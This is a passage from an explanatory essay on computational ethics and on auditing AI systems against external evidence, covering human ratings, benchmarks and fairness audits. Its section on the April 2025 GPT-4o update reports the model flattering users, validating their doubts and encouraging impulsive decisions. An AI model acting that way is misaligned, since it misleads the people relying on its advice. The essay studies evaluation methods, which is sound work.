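# Computational ethics and the auditing of AI systems against external evidence

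## Computational ethics, audits and external evidence

Computational ethics is a field in which researchers express moral principles and judgements as algorithms precise enough for a machine to apply, then use them to evaluate machines and people. Auditing is a much older practice in which an auditor checks a person, organisation or system against a stated criterion, using evidence that others can inspect, and reports to someone who can act on the findings. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system behaves as it should can use computational ethics to specify how it should behave and auditing to find out what it does.

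People who want such checks disagree about what to base them on. Some trust the judgement of people who read the system's answers. Others want records that exist independently of the system and of anyone's reaction to it. When nobody agrees on the right answer, a third group tests whether the system at least treats similar cases alike. A fourth puts more weight on the rules and institutions around the system than on any test of its outputs.

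### Ethics in algorithmic form

*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), written by a group of psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and economists, is the fullest statement of the programme. Awad and colleagues model the programme on David Marr's work on vision. Marr treated seeing as a process that turns one kind of information into another, and tried to describe that process precisely enough to express it mathematically. Engineers could then program parts of it into machines, and their attempts gave psychologists new hypotheses about how human sight works. Awad and colleagues hope for a similar exchange between people who build machines that make moral decisions and people who study how humans make them.

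Computational ethics borrows philosophy's distinction between descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe and do in moral matters, and normative ethics, the study of what is actually right and wrong. The two can conflict. Germany set up a commission in 2016 to decide which principles should govern self-driving cars, and it ruled out using the victims' ages to decide whom a car should spare. Researchers who surveyed the public found that people typically wanted to spare the young, so an engineer programming the car can't follow both the commission's rule and the public's preference.

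The first of the framework's two stages is "formalize". Researchers put normative principles into rules or formal logic, model how people make moral judgements, and look for ways to trade off conflicting values. For example, psychologists have turned the question "what if everyone did that?" into a procedure that estimates how many people would want to do something and be able to, estimates the consequences if all of them did it, and converts the result into a degree of moral acceptability. The procedure gives a value for every case, so an experimenter can find cases where it is wrong, whereas many theories of moral judgement predict only that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others.

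In the second stage, "evaluate", researchers examine how machines and people behave. They can again ask a descriptive question, whether a system decides as humans do, or a normative one, whether it decides as it should. A hiring program that reproduced the prejudices of the people it replaced would do well on the first question and badly on the second.

### Reflective equilibrium and the kidney exchange

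Awad and colleagues connect the stages with reflective equilibrium, a method they adapt from moral philosophy. A person using it compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and, when they conflict, revises one or the other until they fit. In the computational version, researchers express the principles as code, logic or equations, and the judgements as statistics collected from representative samples of experts and the public. The cases can be toy problems, simulations or real decisions, and the researchers choose in advance how to measure the fit, for instance by accuracy or bias.

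Their hypothetical example is kidney exchange. Thousands of patients need a kidney, and thousands of people are willing to donate one, some only under certain conditions. A kidney can go only to a compatible patient, and there are always more patients than donors.

1. The designers start with an obvious principle: arrange as many transplants as possible. It turns out not to settle the matter, because several different arrangements can reach the same maximum while saving different people. They need a way to break ties.
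2. They consult both kinds of ethics. Philosophers' principles go into a consistent set of rules, and surveys show which features of a patient, such as age or how critical the condition is, ordinary people think should count. The designers give those features weights and pose the whole thing as an optimisation problem: find the arrangements with the most transplants, then choose among them by the weights.
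3. Suppose that the resulting rule puts patients in better general health first. It looks reasonable enough.
4. Evaluators now run the rule on data about patients and vary the inputs. Poorer patients drop down the list. The rule contains no reference to income, but poverty tends to bring other illnesses with it, and those illnesses count against the patient.
5. The rule has collided with a judgement that few people would give up, that being poor should not cost someone a kidney. The designers revise the rule to reduce the disadvantage, and the evaluators test it again. They go on until the formal principles and the measured judgements agree.

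Step 5 also changes what the designers know about ethics. They already had a view about poverty and illness, but it was missing from the program because nobody had put it into words.

The method does not determine whether the designers should revise the rule or their judgements. They could keep the rule, decide that giving transplants to healthier people justifies some disadvantage to poorer patients, and reach an equilibrium by adjusting their other judgements to match. They can stop revising once their views are coherent, but coherence doesn't show that they are right. Awad and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They leave the practical steps for reaching equilibrium to later work, treat who decides whether a behaviour is acceptable as a key question, and warn that moral ideas that are hard to formalise may be left out. They also worry that most of the researchers come from rich Western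 countries.

Still, the finding in step 4 doesn't depend on anyone's moral outlook. Someone who thought it acceptable for the rule to push poorer patients down the list could confirm from the same data that it does.

### The parts of an audit

That step amounts to an audit. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes AI auditing as comparing how a system behaves with how it should behave. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that the evaluation must be systematic, independent and based on evidence, and that the standards must exist beforehand. But *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) observed that people had come to use the word "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm. A stricter usage requires a target, a criterion, evidence, an auditor and a recipient.

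The target of an audit is whatever the auditor examines, and a product name alone doesn't describe it precisely enough. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition software, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had set the confidence threshold at 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety uses. The testers replied that 80% was the default setting. Vecchione and colleagues argue that an audit is most meaningful when it covers the conditions of actual use rather than ideal conditions. On that view, the testers were right to use the default, though a police force that followed Amazon's advice would in effect have been using a different system.

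The criterion, or standard of comparison, may be a law, a published rule, an outcome or a principle. In ethics-based auditing, it is a set of ethics principles fixed in advance. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) studies this kind of auditing at a drug company.

Auditors disagree most often about evidence. External evidence consists of records, measurements or documents that someone produced independently of the system and of anyone's reaction to its answers. Harvey and colleagues use the term "ground truth" for something similar, verifiable measurements about the real world, and show that it can be hard to establish even when no moral question arises. They audited a motion-capture system that infers the position of a person's bones from sensors. To check the system's figure for forearm length, an auditor has to decide what counts as that length.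 It could be the length of a bone, which nobody can measure directly in a living person, or the distance between two points on the skin, which changes as the arm turns. Harvey and colleagues compared the system with tape measurements but did not assume the tape was correct. They suggest treating each method as provisionally correct and looking closely at where the two disagree.

The remaining parts of an audit are the auditor and the recipient of the report. The auditor may work inside the company or outside it. Internal audits are useful for catching faults early, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't regard them as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. A third-party audit, by a body independent of both the developer and the user, addresses this objection. The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, and Roman auditors listened to spoken accounts.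 Mökander dates the modern history of the practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give audited financial statements to their investors, who could act on bad news.

### From matched applicants to online platforms

AI auditing draws as much on the study of racial discrimination as on accountancy. In the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups worked with researchers to document how landlords, employers and others treated Black Americans. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups relied on persuasion and sometimes took their findings to the organisations they had studied. By the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development was sponsoring large audits in which Black and white people looked for homes so that researchers could compare how sellers and landlords treated them. According to Vecchione and colleagues, the results influenced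 federal policy.

Even when a researcher matches two human testers for age, height and dress, an employer may respond to a difference the researcher never noticed. Testers also know what the study is about and may act accordingly. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems in their 2004 study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, by sending résumés instead. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, usually sending each employer two stronger and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a Black-sounding name, such as Jamal Jones. They picked the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped those that people did not associate with the intended race.

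Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while the others had to send about 15, so the first group's callback rate was 50% higher. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, nothing else about the applicants could explain the gap. However, the design measures discrimination only up to the callback. Other researchers reviewed more than 100 such hiring studies and found only 13 that followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 pointed to substantial further discrimination after the callback.

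Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying this method to online platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which travel agents across the country used. Agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, and the airline listed its own flights first, even when a rival's was shorter and cheaper. Its president told Congress that the airline had built the system for this purpose. Regulators eventually required the company to disclose its sorting criteria, but Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would achieve much with modern software, whose behaviour depends on its input data as well as its code.

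"Auditing Algorithms: Research Methods for Detecting Discrimination on Internet Platforms" describes five ways to audit a platform. An auditor could read the code, ask users what the platform had shown them, send it automated queries, create fake accounts that behave like users, or recruit many real people as testers. The paper presents the last as the most promising. All five target a single company, which may well fight back, whereas a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general.

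Their case for sampling applies directly to chatbots. Trying a system a few times can uncover some harms, but a platform that personalises its output may treat the next user differently, and one odd result can have many causes. Only repeated, planned tests show a pattern. They could not supply a general criterion, however, and wrote that there was not yet a consensus for algorithms comparable to the accounting standards that financial auditors use.

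### Does a chatbot give tenants fair advice?

Suppose a city's housing office wants to recommend a chatbot to tenants and asks whether the chatbot's advice is fair. A typical user might be a tenant with an expired lease who has always paid the rent and wants to know whether the landlord needs a reason to make them leave.

In the United States, the correct answer to a question about eviction law depends on where the home is. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for people who can't afford a lawyer, announced a database of eviction laws in *New Eviction Laws Database Reveals Striking Differences in Eviction Processes*. It counted only four states, plus Washington, D.C., with "just cause" statutes, which limit the reasons a landlord may evict a tenant.

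An official could spend an afternoon asking the chatbot a dozen questions and form a view of it. This is an impressionistic evaluation, a verdict reached without a fixed sample, criterion or scoring rule. It takes little effort, and a single false answer about eviction is enough to prove that the chatbot can give one, but the evaluation can't show how often that happens. The official will probably ask about the local law and never learn how the chatbot does on the next state's. If a colleague formed the opposite impression, the two would have no way to settle the disagreement.

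A more careful office might hire several hundred people to read the chatbot's answers and rate each one for fairness from one to five. This evaluation has a sample and a scoring rule, and a statistician can calculate a margin of error for the average. It measures how the answers strike readers, which is the right thing to measure for clarity or courtesy. But a rater who doesn't know whether the tenant's state has a just-cause statute can't tell a correct answer from a confident mistake, and hiring more such raters only makes the average of their impressions more precise.

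For an empirical audit, the office first has to define "fair". It might require the advice to be correct under the law where the tenant lives, and about equally accurate for tenants in every state. The auditor then samples questions by a fixed procedure, compares the answers with the statutes and reports the error rate with its uncertainty. If the chatbot answered 340 of 400 randomly chosen questions correctly, the auditor would report an error rate of 15%, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points.

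The data for such a comparison exists. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) turned the eviction database into 6,853 yes-or-no questions covering more than 50 US jurisdictions, each with its answer and the statutes that support it. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) used questions from the same source to test whether a model had learned local law. It grouped versions of the same legal question for many jurisdictions, then scored how well the model separated those where the answer is yes from those where it is no. A model that gives every state the same answer gains nothing on that score, so the score is a good way to detect a chatbot that has learned the majority rule and repeats it everywhere.

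An auditor would have to report several limits of this evidence. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC), in *New Database on Eviction Laws Compares State and Local Eviction Processes* (2021), reports that the database records laws in force on 1 January 2021, so a chatbot that correctly described a newer statute would lose marks unless the auditor updated the answer key. Zheng and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions because open answers are hard to score, but a worried tenant is more likely to write a long account that omits the important fact. Harvey and colleagues would count that against the audit, since they want auditors to test systems with inputs from real use. The criterion also covers only part of what "fair" can mean. If the law lets a landlord evict without a reason, a chatbot passes by accurately telling the tenant so, even if the law itself seems unfair.

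This process still involves people. Legally trained researchers and students wrote every answer in the eviction database after searching the law of each jurisdiction, and they may have made mistakes. Their answers still count as external evidence because they worked from the statutes and not from a chatbot's replies. A lawyer who marks a chatbot's reply four out of five has produced a rating, but the same lawyer produces external evidence if she looks up the statute and writes down the answer and citation without having seen any reply. A fluent reply can't influence that answer, the office can use it again to test next year's chatbot, and anyone who thinks she is wrong can read the statute.

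The same test applies to evidence about moral opinion. In the kidney example, a survey of which patients the public would put first is external evidence of what the public thinks if the researchers carry it out without showing anyone the program's choices.

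## The view that human judgement is the right measure

An auditor can check a chatbot's description of a law against the statute, but no such record shows whether the law is fair or whether a friend should hear a painful truth. People have only their own judgement on questions like these, and defenders of human evaluation argue that any check on an AI system's ethics ultimately depends on that judgement.

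Defenders of this view hold that moral theories have to fit what John Rawls, who named reflective equilibrium, called considered judgements. These are the judgements people make when they are calm, know the facts and have nothing to gain from the answer. If a philosopher proposes that doctors should save as many lives as possible, someone will point out that a surgeon could then kill one healthy patient to supply organs to five others, and most people take that as a reason to change the principle. The designers of the imaginary kidney exchange likewise revised their rule because its effect on poor patients seemed wrong. Someone who wants to replace judgement with a published criterion still has to choose the criterion, and it is hard to see how they could do that without judging.

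Ratings can also give the people affected by a system's answers a say in evaluating it. A tenant can tell whether a chatbot's advice was possible to follow and whether it treated her with respect, while a lawyer with an answer key may miss both. Whether popular opinion can settle what is right is a separate question. Human readers can also catch faults before anyone has built a test for them. A metric detects only the faults its designer thought of, but an experienced reader may notice that an answer flatters the user or leaves out someone the decision will hurt.

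The tenant's experience is a reason to ask the public, while the experienced reader's judgement is a reason to ask experts, and researchers have tried both.

### The public as judge

Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues adapted this test to ethics and noticed that a machine might fail it by answering better than people do. They suggested a comparative test, in which judges say whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

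In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran versions of both tests on GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same questions with a 600-character limit and kept its first answers.

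The final sample of 286 US adults compared the two answers in each of the ten pairs on ten qualities, without knowing that a machine had written any of the answers. They preferred GPT-4's answers on seven: they agreed with them more, and found the author more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and a better person. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not reliably differ. The preference was widespread but mild, with a median overall score of 1.4 on a scale from −10 (choosing the student in every pair) to +10 (choosing GPT-4 in every pair).

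The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% of participants got more than half the pairs right, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length as clues. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, while the students' averaged 324.

Most readers already believe that armed robbery is wrong, so much of this experiment compared how well two authors explained a view that readers already held. Danica Dillion and colleagues used harder cases and a more expert human for comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they first asked 501 US adults to rate moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people, and the adults rated the model's slightly higher. They then compared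 GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes "The Ethicist" column in the New York Times. The 900 raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

This result is awkward for anyone who trusts ratings. Either a 2024 chatbot gave better moral advice than Appiah, a distinguished moral philosopher, or the raters were responding to something else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus leaned towards the second explanation in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He argued that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and hard. The raters' judgements may not have been what Rawls called considered judgements.

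### Whether a better rating means a better answer

The raters may have responded partly to style. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, also attributes the preference for GPT-4 to style.

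A team that included researchers at the Wharton School took 20 questions from "The Ethicist" and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, showed GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing so that its answers would sound like his. Three panels rated the advice blind: 18 ethics experts (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics), 69 MBA students and 100 people recruited online. This time, Scientific American reported, there was "no significant difference" between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. Style may not explain all of GPT-4o's lead, however, because the Wharton team tested an older model on fewer questions with fewer raters, and any of those differences could have hidden a small advantage.

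Readers also respond to who they think is speaking. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications by people and by language models, guessed the source of each and said whether they agreed. They showed no overall preference for either source, but they agreed more with the justifications they believed to be human, whoever had written them. Researchers can hide the source, as Aharoni and colleagues did, but the prose can still influence a reader who doesn't know the author. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds.

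A defender of ratings can reply that style is part of good advice. Someone in distress may need a clear and kind answer, and a correct one does her little good if she can't bear to read it. Aharoni and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can fully separate style from content. The reply is fair about tone, but it doesn't address faults that readers can't see. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researcher Maier warned that advice people rate highly is not necessarily sound. The models in that research had a systematic bias in their yes-or-no answers that human respondents lacked. Readers couldn't detect such a bias from one answer because it only appears across many.

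### How far raters agree

If two raters often disagree when judging the same answers, at least one of them is a poor guide to quality. Researchers therefore report how often raters agree, but the raw percentage of agreement can be misleading.

Suppose two people each read 100 of a chatbot's answers and mark them acceptable or unacceptable. Each accepts 90, and they give the same verdict on 86.

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
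|---|---|---|
| **First rater accepts** | 83 | 7 |
| **First rater rejects** | 7 | 3 |

Agreement of 86% sounds high. But two people who each accepted nine answers in ten at random, without reading them, would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

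κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18 ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. An auditor looking for bad answers could learn from the low figure here that the raters mostly disagree about which answers are bad, since each rejected ten but only three were the same. If each rater had accepted 50 answers and the two had still agreed on 86, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.72.

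Careful coding by trained people can also be unreliable. In a study by Aharoni and colleagues, participants explained how they had spotted the chatbot, and two trained raters sorted the explanations into themes, such as whether the chatbot's text was formal or casual. Only one theme, rational versus emotional, reached even moderate reliability, with a weighted kappa of 0.65, which gives partial credit for near misses. The researchers analysed only that theme.

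Kappa can't show that raters are right. Two people with the same prejudice could score a perfect 1.

### Five parts of moral competence

Asking more specific questions can produce more careful judgements. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object to tests that only count how often a model's verdict matches the human one. They point out that a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. They divide moral competence into five abilities: noticing which features of a situation matter, weighing them, explaining why they matter, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and recognising what further information is needed.

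The researchers began with 12 vignettes from earlier research. Six language models from 2024 and early 2025 answered questions about each vignette. Members of the public did too, and the researchers chose the best of their answers. Then 590 online raters compared answers in pairs on each of the five abilities. No model did significantly worse than the selected human answers on any ability, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its lead in noticing relevant features was equivalent to raters preferring its answer in about 58% of comparisons with the human answers.

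Kilov and colleagues suspected that the way the vignettes were written had made the task easier for the models. Writers of test dilemmas leave out details such as the weather and brand names, use loaded words like "steal", and usually end with a choice, so almost everything left in the text is relevant. The researchers prepared 12 new scenarios with less loaded language, mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, and recruited 586 raters. On these scenarios, three of the six models were significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest, would have won about 41% of its comparisons with human answers. The other three models did about as well as people. None of the six differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

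The reversal fits their explanation, but the irrelevant details were not the only change. The models could have seen the published vignettes in training, but not the new ones. Most of the new raters lived in Britain, while most of the earlier ones were North American. The scores are also out of date, since newer models have replaced all six. Test designers can still learn that the choice of cases can reverse the result even when the questions to the raters stay the same.

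Kilov and colleagues also collected answers to the new scenarios from professional philosophers. They expected these answers to do better than the public's, but they did no better on any of the five abilities. Moral philosophers may have no special skill with everyday dilemmas, or the raters, who were all members of the public, may have been unable to recognise it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and the same doubt applies to Appiah's defeat.

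The headline figure of "nearly three-quarters" also makes the raters' agreement look much further above chance than it was. On average, 72% to 73% of those who compared the same two answers chose the more popular one. But the more popular answer always gets at least half the votes, and if eight people chose by flipping coins, the larger group would contain about 64% of them on average. A simulation by Kilov and colleagues confirmed that their raters agreed more than they would have by chance.

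### Philosophers' marking schemes

Experts can also set the standard before they see any answers. For *MoReBench* (2025), professional philosophers wrote rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each rubric lists and weights the considerations that a good analysis should include, and an automated judge checks whether a model's answer includes each one.

Strong models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test underestimated the models, because no open-ended answer covers everything relevant and a model may leave out a consideration it is able to find. Seth Lazar was also one of the researchers on *Discerning What Matters*. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' own task of writing a rubric for each dilemma. On a sample of 100 cases, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84% to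 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' open-ended answers.

Zhu and Lazar then looked into why the scores were low and found that many of the philosophers' criteria combined several requirements. A criterion might require a proposal to be both "suitable and humane", and an answer that met only one of these requirements got no credit. The philosophers were supposed to, under *MoReBench*'s instructions, write criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria against that instruction and propose a rewrite for each one that failed, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

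This is strong evidence that the original scores depended on how the philosophers worded their criteria, but weaker evidence that the models reason well, since more general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the revised test hardly distinguishes between them. In the rubric-writing results, Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, captured 86% of the philosophers' considerations, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although Llama's own open-ended answers scored only 53.5. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. Another possible explanation is that the automated judge accepted loose matches.

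By this stage language models had answered the questions, rewritten the criteria, reviewed the rewrites and marked the results, so little remained of the human judgement that was meant to be the measure. There is also no human score for comparison, so, as Zhu and Lazar point out, nobody can say whether meeting 60% of a philosopher's criteria is better or worse than a person would do. They recommend giving people and models the same tasks, and having humans supervise any rubrics that models write.

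A rubric also reflects its author's views. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks. Expert judgement can still be useful, just as patients have good reason to listen to doctors when most of them agree, even though doctors sometimes disagree. But a benchmark that records a single answer per question doesn't show which questions experts would disagree about.

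### The same verdict for different reasons

A model may agree with human raters on every verdict but for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested for this with 500 short moral questions from an existing benchmark. Three people and seven models judged each question and gave their reasons. The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of questions.

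Machidon and colleagues report kappas of about 0.85 for these models. Combined with 89% agreement, this implies chance agreement of only about 22%, which is too low for questions with two equally common answers. The calculation probably pooled several kinds of question with different labels, which makes chance matches rarer. For a single set of yes-or-no questions with an even split, 89% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, which is still good.

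The models' reasons matched the human annotators' less well. In one question, a driver says he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the humans and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether its driver owes a toll, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. Across all the questions about excuses, the annotators' most common classification was "irrelevant", at 38%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The moral principle annotators most often named in these cases was keeping promises, which the models chose much less often.

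A difference like this could matter in a new case. If a model rejects the driver's excuse only because theft is bad, it may accept an equally irrelevant excuse that involves no wrongdoing. In one question, which was a small test of this, a person says he needn't walk the dog soon because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators rejected the excuse as irrelevant, but one of the smaller models accepted it.

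But the annotators also disagreed with one another about reasons. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of chosen principles by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in either. For excuses, the average overlap was 0.27 between two annotators and 0.24 between an annotator and a model, so on this measure the models were barely further from people than people were from each other. The gap was somewhat wider for everyday wrongdoing, with an overlap of 0.42 between annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model. The consistent lean towards "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference than the low overlap is. Even that evidence comes from five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds, and Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

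### The facsimile problem

Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities took this caution further in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, they distinguish moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing those answers based on the considerations that make them appropriate. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

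Raters are badly placed to tell whether a model has worked out a moral argument or reproduced one, because both can read equally well. The models' training data includes the well-known dilemmas and centuries of commentary on them. Haas and colleagues want evaluators to write questions that no model has seen, with details chosen to mislead a system that is guessing at the expected answer. They also want to test whether models can tell details that matter morally from details that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

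People can't inspect a human adviser's reasons any more than a language model's. They decide whether a friend has good judgement from what the friend says and does over the years. That record is useful because people have a fair idea of how human judgement carries over from one situation to another, but they have much less experience of how a model's does. Someone who needs advice today gets the same words whether or not there is competence behind them, but Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will go on performing well at scale, which matters a great deal if the model is helping to allocate organ transplants.

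Their proposal also depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide that the surprise party is relevant and the day of the week is not. The facsimile problem is therefore a much weaker objection to human judgement in general than to rating polished answers to familiar questions.

Joshua May, one of the *Nature* paper's contributors, doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more positive, describing frontier models as probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It advises doubters to test this by putting any moral problem they like to a very capable model. This test relies on impressions, and an incident at OpenAI gives some idea of how reliable such impressions are.

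### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

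User ratings had contributed to the fault. The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback then failed to reveal the problem. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, and the company's standard automated evaluations also looked good.

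Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model by hand before launch, had said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

This seems clearly to be a failure of user ratings. The users were the people affected, as the case for ratings recommends, but they were judging a system that was flattering them, and Rawls would have excluded judgements from people with a stake in the answer. The experts did better, though their expertise was in how models behave rather than in ethics. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it, so the company had a sense of unease without a clear diagnosis. No public count exists of how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If that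 happens before most launches, their warning in April was much less informative than it seems in hindsight.

OpenAI said it would let qualitative concerns of this kind block future launches, even when user trials looked good, and would add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-launch checks. It had no such evaluations in April, although its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. The testers could say only that something felt off. With a fixed set of conversations and a rule for what counts as flattery, they could have reported how often the new version flattered people and whether the old one did so less often.

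## The view that behaviour should be checked against external evidence

People who favour empirical audits want auditors to have the kind of figures that OpenAI's testers lacked. Checking a system against external evidence appeals to them mainly because somebody else can repeat the work. A second auditor with the same questions, answer key and scoring rule should get nearly the same result, and if she doesn't, the two auditors can look for the questions on which they differ. The check can also reveal errors that nobody involved expected. A developer may believe that its chatbot gives sound legal advice, and tenants may love it, but the advice can still contradict the statute. Ratings can't show that the raters are wrong, because they use the raters' own judgments as the standard. An auditor who draws her cases at random can also calculate how far chance might have moved the result, so readers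 know how much to rely on it.

In return, she can only ask questions for which evidence exists, and she has a good deal to do before she asks any.

### From a worry to a measurement

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve or refuse loans, and a consumer group suspects the system is unfair to women. To test this suspicion, an auditor has to turn it into a claim that could prove false, for example that among people who repay their loans, the system approves women less often than men.

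The claim being checked already contains a criterion, and a different criterion might give the opposite verdict. This happened with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people. Its developer answered that a given score meant much the same risk in both groups. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that an auditing tool has since confirmed both claims. The two sides had applied different definitions of fairness to the same data, so more data would not have ended the argument.

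Regulators sometimes supply a criterion. Under the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use in employment cases, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the most successful group's is a sign of discrimination. Safety has no equivalent yet, and Vadlamani and colleagues complain that much safety research assumes people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

The bank's auditor could use credit records as evidence, because they show who repaid earlier loans and nobody wrote them with the AI system in mind. She would have to report that the records don't show whether people refused by every lender would have repaid, since those people never had the chance.

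An auditor should settle the sample and the scoring before she sees any results. Otherwise, even an honest auditor could try several definitions of unfairness and report the one that produced a gap. If she tests ten unrelated claims about a system with no faults, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

An auditor should test the system in the form customers use, including its hidden instructions, with applications that look real. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as a warning that developers can engineer good results on a benchmark.

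Comparing the decisions with the credit records is then mostly counting. The auditor reports the difference with its margin of error and publishes the cases and the scoring rule so that others can check them. She may want to hold some cases back, because a developer could train the next version of its system on the published ones.

An audit's result applies to the version tested. An audit of GPT-4o in March 2025 would have been out of date by the end of April. A system can also get worse without an update if different people start using it or their circumstances change, so Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to monitor each system for as long as it is in use.

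### A health score that passed one check and failed another

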